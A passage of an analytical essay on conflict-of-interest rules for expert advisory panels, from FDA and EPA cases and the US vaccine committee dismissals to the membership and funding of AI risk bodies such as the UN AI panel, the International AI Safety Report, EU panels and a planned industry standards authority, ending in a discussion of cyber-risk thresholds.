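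People also judge a panel by what it decides. In *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate* (Árvai, Gray and colleagues, 2020), the same researchers told participants both who sat on a board and what it had recommended. Participants considered boards more legitimate when they recommended stricter protection. They suspected industry-dominated boards of wanting to protect business, but the mix of members had no measurable effect on how legitimate they considered a board. Perhaps membership matters mainly when people have no other information to judge a board by.

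Neither experiment tested complete exclusion. Every board that Drummond and colleagues described had at least 20 per cent industry scientists, and removing the last few could have a larger or smaller effect than reducing a majority. The boards were also hypothetical, so participants could not judge them on years of good or bad advice.

Other experiments have examined whom the public trusts. In *Public perception of scientists*, participants choosing scientists for a local advisory role preferred university scientists to those in industry or government. A panel that replaces company scientists with government ones may therefore gain little trust. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* surveyed 1,580 people about Philip Morris International, a foundation it funded and the charity Cancer Research UK. Respondents trusted the company least, but did not completely distrust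 it. They trusted the foundation more before they learned who funded it. A rule that excludes only a company's own employees would therefore still let the company take part through an organisation the public trusts more.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Governments and companies that must act on an assessment have other concerns. In a widely used framework published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2003, David Cash and colleagues argued that scientific information influences decisions when the people involved consider it credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information rests on sound evidence and argument. Salient information answers a question that decision-makers face, in time for them to use it. Legitimate information comes from a process that treats people with different interests and values fairly.

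Cash and colleagues warned that efforts to improve one of these qualities can damage the others. Suppose a panel must recommend a limit on a solvent. Company engineers could explain which processes use the solvent and what a factory would have to change, which would make the report more salient. Their presence might also persuade manufacturers that the process was fair. But workers who breathe the solvent might think it unfair, and some scientists would doubt the panel's conclusions. Exclusion can therefore raise a panel's legitimacy with one audience while lowering it with another.

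*Conflicts of Interest and FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (McComas and Sherman, 2004) provides some evidence about professional audiences. The 2003 survey that covered committee members also included 273 people in the audience, 82 per cent of whom were paid to attend by an employer or organisation. Only 16 per cent wanted the FDA to bar members with conflicts from taking part in any capacity, and 88 per cent agreed that getting the best experts means accepting some conflicts. When respondents rated the importance of ten features of a meeting, the absence of conflicts came last, at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for top experts and 5.8 for full disclosure.

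These people were mostly not the patients who would take the drugs, and some may have worked for companies that benefit from lenient rules. Only about a fifth of the audience responded, and Sherman chaired the FDA's own advisory committee council. Still, 72 per cent said they were generally willing to accept the committees' recommendations, so a complete ban was apparently not necessary for this audience to accept them.

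### Whether excluded companies fight harder

If participation makes companies more willing to accept a finding, excluded companies should attack findings more often than included ones. Nobody seems to have measured this systematically, and some individual cases fit the prediction while others contradict it.

Tobacco companies and Monsanto fought IARC, which gave them no vote, but companies also fight bodies that let them take part. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group whose representatives had participated in the IPCC's review, accused one of the panel's authors of improperly altering a chapter. An ExxonMobil employee sat on a panel that reviewed the EPA's cancer assessment of ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. After the EPA published a strict final assessment in 2016, the American Chemistry Council asked the agency to correct it. The manufacturer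 Huntsman took the dispute to court and lost in 2024.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example in favor of including interested parties. Engineers from companies that used these chemicals sat on expert panels that judged how soon each use could end. Governments relied on the panels' advice, and industry largely carried out the changes. The engineers knew which substitutes worked in practice, and companies could hardly dismiss a change as impossible when their own staff had called it feasible. However, these panels judged alternatives rather than the danger of the chemicals, and some manufacturers expected to profit from selling the substitutes.

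Whether a company accepts a finding probably depends more on what the finding would cost it than on whether it had a seat on the panel. A manufacturer that can sell a replacement has a reason to accept an unfavourable finding, while one that may lose its main product has a reason to fight it, whoever wrote it. But exclusion also lets the company complain that the panel refused to hear people who understood the product. A right of reply like NICE's would weaken that complaint.

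### Deborah Rice and the flame-retardant panel

Companies can also use conflict rules to remove their critics. In February 2007 Deborah Rice, a toxicologist at Maine's public health agency, chaired a panel of five outside experts who reviewed the EPA's draft safety levels for a group of flame retardants. One was decaBDE, which manufacturers used in televisions and other electronics. A week before the panel met, Rice had told Maine's legislature that decaBDE should be eliminated.

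In May the American Chemistry Council asked the EPA to remove Rice, arguing that a "fervent advocate" of a ban could not lead an independent review. The EPA met the Council in June and deleted Rice's comments from the published report in August. PBS NewsHour's *Ouster of Scientist from EPA Panel Shows Industry Clout* (2013) reports that an official called Rice a day later to tell her. The agency did not announce the change publicly until November, when it cited "the perception of a potential conflict of interest".

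Rice replied that the state had asked her to review the chemical as part of her job and that nobody was paying her to call it dangerous. By the usual definition, she had a strong opinion but no financial conflict. But EPA staff had asked panel members whether they had taken public positions on the chemicals, and Rice had said no. When asked again the day after the testimony, she reported no changes. Her answers were a reason to correct the declaration and perhaps to choose another chair, but they hardly justified erasing her scientific comments.

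The EPA did not treat industry scientists the same way. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, examined seven EPA panels from 2007 and identified 17 members who worked for makers of the chemicals under review, had funding from companies with a stake, or had, in the group's view, publicly overstated a chemical's safety. The group thus mixed financial interests with opinions, as it had accused the EPA of doing in Rice's case. But the 17 included the ExxonMobil employee on the panel for ethylene oxide, a chemical ExxonMobil made.

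Rice's removal may have changed little in the assessment. The EPA found that she had not influenced the other reviewers, who had made similar comments, and it kept the animal study that the Council had objected to. But the Environmental Working Group noted that only Rice had pointed out that the risks from related flame retardants add up. In 2009 the EPA's inspector general concluded that the agency had broken no law or official guidance. Later that year, manufacturers agreed to phase out decaBDE.

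### The EPA's bar on its own grant holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists with current EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that people who depend on an agency's money cannot advise it independently, and said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years. Critics replied that the EPA does not pay grant holders to reach a particular conclusion, and that Pruitt wanted committees that would favour weaker regulation.

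The rule exempted grants to state, tribal and local governments and added no restriction on scientists with industry funding. *General public sees government science advisers through political lens, ASU researcher finds* (ASU News, 2020) reports that by 2020 industry scientists had replaced some of the academics on the Science Advisory Board, and about half the members came from outside universities.

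Even with its new members, the board drafted reports at the end of 2019 that criticised several of the administration's own proposals, including one to reduce protection for streams and wetlands. Legal Planet's *Political Bias Versus Scientific Integrity* calls this result reassuring for people who believe in the integrity of science. Advocates of participation could fairly cite the episode too.

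The EPA's review of the legal limit on fine particles, which people inhale deep into their lungs, went less smoothly. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists who were helping with it. He left the work to the seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, and the EPA said this would make the review more efficient. In April 2019 the committee told Wheeler that it lacked some of the expertise it needed and asked him to restore the panel or appoint a similar one. He instead appointed a dozen consultants whom committee members could question in writing.

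The disbanded specialists met anyway that October, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. They concluded that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air did not protect health, and recommended 8 to 10. Two months later, most of the official committee advised keeping the limit at 12, and the EPA kept it there in 2020. Under the next administration, most members of a new committee recommended 8 to 10, and the EPA chose 9 in 2024. Some of the disbanded specialists also advised on this later review, which weakens it as confirmation of their earlier conclusion. The official committee's request for help is better evidence that it had lost knowledge because of the change, since its members had no obvious reason to overstate what they didn't know.

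Two courts rejected the EPA's bar on grant holders in 2020 because the agency had not justified it properly. In February a federal judge in New York found that the EPA had given no adequate reason for the rule. In April an appeals court in Washington held that the agency had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier position that the government's ordinary ethics rules allowed grant holders to serve. Neither court ruled that a grant can never create a conflict of interest.

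Later administrations also changed the entire membership. In March 2021 Michael Regan, the next head of the EPA, dismissed everyone on the Science Advisory Board and the air committee and invited them to reapply, saying that this would restore scientific integrity. In January 2025 the incoming administration dismissed both groups again. Members who expect to be dismissed may find it harder to give unwelcome advice, whatever their financial interests.

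### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. Christensen, Howard and McPhillips (2026), in *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*, report that Kennedy called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". He also cited a 2009 inspection that found omissions in 97 per cent of disclosure forms. The inspection covered advisers across the CDC's committees in 2007, and an incomplete form does not necessarily hide a conflict.

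Two months after the dismissals, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues published a count of the conflicts that vaccine advisers had declared at meetings. On the committee Kennedy dismissed, the share of members with a declared conflict fell from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17. The count could have missed undeclared ties, but Kennedy did not identify disqualifying ties for each of the 17 people he dismissed.

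Kennedy named eight replacements within two days. Two of them had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, which gave them a financial tie to the company's opponents. Many of the new members had criticised vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC shortened its list of vaccines recommended for all children without consulting even the new committee.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members and all the new committee's votes. He wrote that only six of the 15 current members appeared to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines" (quoted in Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He also objected to the rushed appointments, which had skipped the normal search and vetting, according to *A win for your access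 to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* in Your Local Epidemiologist, a newsletter critical of Kennedy. The ruling therefore concerned the new members' expertise and the government's procedure more than the old members' finances.

The government argued that the committee was "purely advisory" and that Kennedy could change the vaccine schedule without its vote. NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026) adds that the government's lawyers attributed the changes to different interpretations of the data. The committee had to cancel its March meeting, and its members received conflicting accounts of whether the government had dissolved it. Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the administration appealed in May.

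Many of the people who had to act on the new committee's advice did not accept it. The paediatricians' academy published its own vaccine schedule, and several states formed alliances to make recommendations without the CDC. Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of Americans trusted the academy and about four in ten were confident that Kennedy provided trustworthy health information. Kennedy was divisive long before the dismissals, so the poll does not isolate their effect. But removing advisers in the name of independence clearly did not end disagreement about whom to believe.

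Trust in a panel may depend as much on who appears to control it as on who sits on it. *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (2025) argues that an agency seems more legitimate when it resists political pressure and less legitimate when it gives in. If that also applies to advisory panels, a minister who replaces a whole panel could reduce trust in it by more than the departure of a few conflicted members would increase it.

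### What makes an exclusion rule defensible

Whoever defines "interest" has power over the panel, because almost every expert has some tie that a broad enough definition would cover. A congressional bill drafted in 2013, for example, would have let people with company ties serve on the EPA's Science Advisory Board if they disclosed those ties, but would have kept members out of any activity that even indirectly involved reviewing their own work. Grifo (2013), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected in *Testimony of Francesca T. Grifo, Ph.D* that the second provision would disqualify some of the most specialised scientists even if their work was one of hundreds of relevant studies.

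A defensible rule would start with whether a panelist has a stake in the outcome. The ExxonMobil employee on the ethylene oxide panel had one, because the company would lose sales if the panel found the gas more dangerous. Rice would have earned the same whatever her panel concluded. Grifo, like the National Academies, would treat strong opinions separately from financial conflicts.

The agency should also publish its criteria before it chooses anyone, stating which ties count, how large they must be and how far back they go. Grifo recommended that agencies post candidates' CVs and any waivers online and let the public comment on the choices. Outsiders could then have challenged Rice's declaration before the panel met, instead of months after it had finished.

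Whether a rule is applied evenly is harder to check, but a simple test is to imagine the same tie belonging to someone with the opposite opinion. A rule that bars a manufacturer's paid consultant should also bar a paid witness for people suing the manufacturer. If public statements about a chemical disqualify a scientist who calls it dangerous, they should also disqualify one who calls it safe. The EPA's treatment of Rice fails this test if the Environmental Working Group's examples are accurate. Kennedy's replacement of the vaccine committee also looks weak by this test, because the new members included people with ties to litigation against a vaccine maker.

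The person who applies the criteria may have interests too. In *What's It To Me?*, Bruton and Sacco asked more than 200 people to judge financial conflicts of interest in academic research. Those who believed they would benefit a little if the research went ahead judged the conflicts more leniently. A minister who wants a particular finding, or an agency under industry pressure, could likewise be swayed towards leniency or severity. An ethics office that neither controls would be a better judge.

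Excluded experts also need a timely way to appeal. Rice learned of the decision after the EPA had carried it out, and the inspector general later considered only whether the agency had followed the rules. The courts took more than two years to overturn the bar on grant holders, and the ruling on the vaccine committee came nine months after the dismissals. A better procedure would give the expert written reasons and a short time to reply, and someone who did not make the original choice would then decide the matter before the panel starts work. If new information emerges later, the panel could keep the expert's comments in the report and publish the information beside them.

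## Who sits on the bodies that judge the dangers of AI

The bodies that judge the dangers of AI are so new that some have chosen members, or begun looking for leaders, before settling their conflict-of-interest rules. The United Nations has a scientific panel, and more than 30 countries and organisations have nominated advisers to an international safety report. The EU has a panel of experts and a code of practice for AI developers, and three companies plan their own standards authority.

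| Body | Who judges | Who supplies evidence | Who pays | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, four with main jobs at large US technology firms | Published research, much of it from developers | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Members serve in a personal capacity; no individual declarations published with the first report |
| International AI Safety Report | A chair and more than 30 writers, none from a frontier AI company | Published research, including developers' own; companies comment on a draft | The British government and the research institute Mila provide the staff | Writers control the content; their employers are public |
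| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts | Published research and documents the European Commission obtains from developers | The EU | Experts must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests |
| EU code of practice | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it | Nearly 1,000 participants, with separate workshops for developers | The EU | Developers could comment but not draft |
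| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Developers, through tests before release | Mostly industry, under the original proposal | None announced |

### Company employees on the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research each year on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* draws on Oweke's experience representing 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel, but widely agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies.

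Four of the 40 members nevertheless work mainly for such companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Those four employers are American, but other members have ties to companies elsewhere. One is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, and another co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. A third founded Alibaba's cloud business but now runs a research laboratory.

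More than 2,600 people applied, so the UN did not need company employees to fill the seats. The best reason to include them is that they know things outsiders don't. But members serve in a personal capacity, and an employee of Google DeepMind presumably can't tell the panel about unpublished tests without the company's permission. The panel may therefore have taken on the conflict of interest without getting much of the private information that would justify it.

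Including them did not win the US government's support either. It voted against the panel's appointments in February 2026. None of the four represents the United States on the list, and the two members who do are university professors.

The panel published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026 without declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected to this in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, and also to the panel's naming its funders without giving amounts or conditions. They did not regard either omission as evidence that industry had captured the panel. They wanted it to publish every member's interests in detail, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended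 creating the panel.

According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the UN's AI panel, so they left its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write them. The panel does not appear to have published a policy since. At the climate panel, member governments adopt such rules. The AI panel's arrangement keeps governments at a distance, but it also means that the panel's leaders will decide which of their own and their colleagues' ties count as conflicts.

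The panel also depends on the companies for evidence. It warned in its report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel's claims about what AI can do relied heavily on results from developers and organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. They accepted that the panel might use such evidence but wanted it to explain how it corrected for the source. One simple way to do this would be to label each result as coming from the developer, an outsider given access by the developer, or an outsider using the public version of a model.

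Readers can't tell whether the four company employees disagreed with the others, because the panel presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Researchers have studied the effect of members' ties at the FDA, but they can't do the same here unless the panel starts recording who dissented and on what.

### Independent writers and company reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), involves companies less in its drafting. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The writers have full discretion over the content and work mainly at universities, research institutes and non-profit groups.

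Outside specialists review early drafts. Three groups then review a combined draft: advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept, an arrangement close to the middle position.

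The categories do not cleanly separate industry from other reviewers. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, appears among the civil society reviewers. A separate list names informal reviewers without giving their employers. It includes James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Tino Cuéllar, who by September 2026 was Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

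Some of the writers' employers also work with the companies. Apollo Research tests models for developers before release, and OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. These ties are much weaker than a job at OpenAI, and they give the writers useful knowledge. But CSPI's broad definition of a conflict would probably exclude several of these writers.

Bengio and colleagues still needed evidence from companies. They relied partly on developers' security analyses to show that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. They also reported that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Those companies ran or commissioned the tests and decided how much to publish.

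The British government also has a stake. Its AI Security Institute provides nine of the 14 staff in the report's secretariat and has signed cooperation agreements with leading AI companies. The secretariat's influence is limited because the writers control the text, but staff who organise reviews and deadlines can still affect which comments get attention.

### The EU's expert panel and its code of practice

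The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must publish declarations of interests, and the Commission's AI Office must manage any conflicts. The panel can warn the Commission that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself. The Commission can therefore obtain evidence from companies that have no seat on the panel.

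The rule's strictness depends on who counts as a provider. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A professor whose university laboratory releases a model could therefore struggle to qualify, although they may have less at stake than a colleague whose research depends on a grant from Google.

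Developers had a larger role in the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, which explains how they can comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others could comment. The chairs also met developers in separate workshops. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave developers privileged access.

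The workshops had a practical purpose, because the code tells developers how to test and protect their models, and developers know which instructions are workable. But they would also benefit from weaker instructions. The Commission could have published minutes of the workshops, with trade secrets removed, so that everyone could see the developers' arguments.

Not every company that took part accepted the full code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter lets each company define its own levels of risk and explain why it considers a level acceptable. The Commission can challenge the explanation, but the code does not set a common threshold for AI danger.

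### A standards authority planned by three companies

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a different kind of body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He ran Google DeepMind at the time and has since become its chair. The body would test the most capable models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. According to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

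The model for the proposal was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers and is funded by them. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent technical experts would hold most board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within about a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

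On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

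Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal involvement. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 李 recounts The Information's findings at greater length. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

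This removed an essential part of the FINRA model. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A body without a similar overseer could weaken its tests whenever its members wanted, and a member could leave if the tests became inconvenient. An independent majority on the board would help only if the companies could not choose and dismiss the people in it.

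The body's planned tasks include supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, and certifying auditors. The companies would then pay for the body that decides who is qualified to audit them. They had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models.

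The search for leaders shows how few people with the expertise have no ties. The possible scientific advisers 李 names include Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre, and Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit evaluator METR. The companies had not approached everyone on their list. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched the authority or published any rules on conflicts of interest.

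### Industry money and the charge of a cartel

Hassabis wrote that funding for such a body would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need expensive computing power and excellent staff. A government agency paying civil service salaries would struggle to hire people who earn several times as much at AI companies. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concern within the industry that the government's testing centre lacks the money and technical expertise to examine the newest models properly.

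This is a good argument for charging the companies, but it doesn't show that they should run the body. US drug companies pay large fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products, but the agency still makes the decision. A legally required fee also protects the recipient better than a donation, because a company that dislikes a finding can't stop paying. Staff might still go easy on companies they hope to join later, so the body would need rules on future employment as well as current interests.

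Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Gomez accepts the need for guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

The worry is reasonable. If required tests cost $10 million, they would take 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion development budget but 10 per cent of a $100 million one. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier, but the new authority would decide where the frontier begins. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. They would avoid the early costs but might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

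Cohere has a commercial interest too. A rival has a strong reason to expose a rule that is needlessly expensive, but less reason to expose one that is too weak, because it would also benefit from the weak rule. Adding more companies to the authority would therefore make it fairer to competitors, but would not necessarily make the public safer.

US Senator Bernie Sanders thinks technology leaders can't be trusted to set safety standards or keep their promises to slow down. At an event in Washington, according to The Standard, he called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Binding rules would stop companies from abandoning their commitments, but they would not determine who writes the technical tests, and a legislature could make a weak industry standard compulsory.

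In an October letter, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models with dangerous hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents. Six companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House a month earlier, but the scientists considered voluntary commitments inadequate and wanted independent oversight, CNA reports. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures.

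An international body would be harder for three American companies to control, but creating one could take years, as the UN chemicals panel has shown. It would be quicker for governments to let the companies' authority develop tests while an outside body approves them and decides what counts as passing. The companies could then contribute their money and technical knowledge without setting the danger threshold.

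### How many experts have no stake

Industry employs a large share of AI specialists. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs from US universities took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the company figure covers many more countries and includes much spending that is not research, but public funders clearly can't match what companies spend.

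Stanford University's AI Index team found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, though universities still produced more of the most-cited research. A panel assessing AI's effects on jobs, for example, should find plenty of qualified people without company ties. A panel judging whether the safeguards on an unreleased model work may have to choose almost entirely from the company's staff and a few outsiders the company has given access.

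Identifying conflicts by employer alone also makes the pool of unconflicted experts look larger than it is. A professor may have a company grant, free computing time or shares from an earlier job. Oweke argues that industry funding draws research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. If so, even academics with no company money may know more about the questions that companies chose to fund than about other questions.

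The small pool of experts also means that the same people sit on several bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the international safety report and led one of the groups that drafted the EU code. Two other members of the UN panel are senior advisers to the safety report. Agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than if different people had reached the same conclusion separately.

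Bengio also signed the October letter and co-leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. His public views are not a financial conflict, but WHO's exception for leaders of organisations with a fixed position might apply. An even-handed rule would apply to Bengio's roles in the same way as to those of an equally prominent scientist who led a non-profit and thought the dangers exaggerated.

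### Nine company insiders among 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts but got very little input from frontier AI companies. Of the 227 who stated their type of employer, nine (4 per cent) worked for a frontier AI company, 30 for other companies, and 156 for universities or other research organisations.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, participants estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause different levels of harm over five years. The researchers counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

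On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments took no further measures, and at about 12 per cent with practical, cost-effective ones. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate without further measures was at least 10 per cent.

The published averages do not show whether insiders were more or less worried than the other participants, because Saeri and colleagues did not report results by employer. Even if they had, nine insiders would be too few for a useful comparison. If three of the nine held some opinion, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all such insiders who hold it would run from about 7 to 70 per cent. For many risks the number of insiders would be smaller than nine, since participants rated only the risks they knew about. As few as 34 people claimed expertise in a given risk,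 and 4 per cent of 34 is about one person.

Insiders with unusual knowledge would also have had little effect on the averages. If 4 per cent of the participants raised their estimates by 25 percentage points, the average would rise by one point. Insiders could have had more influence by persuading others with their written reasons. But the reasons were anonymous, so participants could not tell whether to give one more weight because its writer had seen a company's private tests, or less because the writer was protecting an employer. The Delphi method uses anonymity to reduce deference to famous names, but anonymity also removes the disclosure that advocates of letting interested parties participate rely on.

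The near-absence of company employees among the participants probably matters more for some answers than others. Participants rated developers of general-purpose AI among the most responsible for addressing the risks, alongside governments and standards bodies. Company employees have an obvious interest in that question, so including few of them may have made the answer more credible. They might have been more useful in judging how well practical safeguards work, because they know which ones their employers already use and how often those fail.

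The panel could be biased in the other direction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to assign extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though the researchers state that it did not influence data collection or analysis. Two of its employees are contributing authors. A bank has less at stake than an AI developer, but it uses AI and could face costs if governments made users responsible for harm.

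Six of the international safety report's writers are also contributing authors of the survey. Even with 272 participants, the survey drew partly on the same small community.

### Matt Clifford's recusal

Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, including work on AI safety. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. In August they agreed he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company and did not use ARIA's information to help it.

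Clifford's new role became public on 2 September, and two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the government with questions. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, saying he did not want the job to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". The science minister, McDonald (2026), described these events in a letter to Onwurah.

Clifford agreed to stay under stricter conditions until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor. He had to withdraw from any decision about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the government every two weeks on how it was applying the conditions.

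Clifford resigned before anyone could find out whether recusal would have prevented biased decisions. Officials had agreed on the first set of conditions privately, so critics learned of the conflict before they could judge the safeguards. Publishing the conditions with the announcement might have helped.

But the stricter conditions are harder to apply to AI than to medicine, and better publicity would not solve that problem. A doctor with shares in one drug company can leave the room when a committee discusses that company's drug. On a panel that judges the dangers of AI, an employee of a frontier AI company would have an interest in most of the agenda. Anthropic, for example, has interests in AI research funding, safety standards, access to computing power and the treatment of its rivals. A recusal rule broad enough to cover such interests would leave the employee as little more than an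 observer.

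## Whether outsiders can get AI companies' evidence without giving them a vote

An AI company employee who has to withdraw from most of a panel's agenda can still give the panel documents and answer its questions. The panel then depends on companies for evidence that may count against them. It would need a great deal of this evidence to set a common AI danger threshold, because the threshold has to mean the same thing for every company's models.

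### From companies' wording to a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues started with what three leading developers had written about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on outcomes, and a model reaches it by helping attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, are based on what a model can do. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic had a cyber category but never settled on a threshold for it, and dropped the category in February 2026 while continuing to test for the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four later revisions, which the comparison does not cover.

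A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues thought the two thresholds described similar enough harms to translate into a common minimum. They found no equivalent at the other companies for OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI later decided Astra had reached.

For the translation, they used expected harm as a common unit:

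expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 100,000 times a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 150,000 and the success rate to 2 per cent, expected harm rises to $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. An assessor would repeat the calculation for each kind of attack and add up the results.

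The chance that an attack succeeds is often a product too, because several stages may all have to work. If each of five stages succeeds half the time, about 3 per cent of attacks succeed. If a model raises the rate to 70 per cent at each stage, about 17 per cent succeed. A moderate improvement at every stage can therefore multiply the harm by more than five.

The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues give a model an exposure of 1 if the public can use it through the company's servers, and less than 1 if the company restricts access. Exposure can exceed 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. In the example, limiting the model to vetted customers might reduce exposure to 0.25 and the added harm to $100 million. If the safeguards work less well than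 the company believes and exposure is actually 0.5, the added harm is $200 million.

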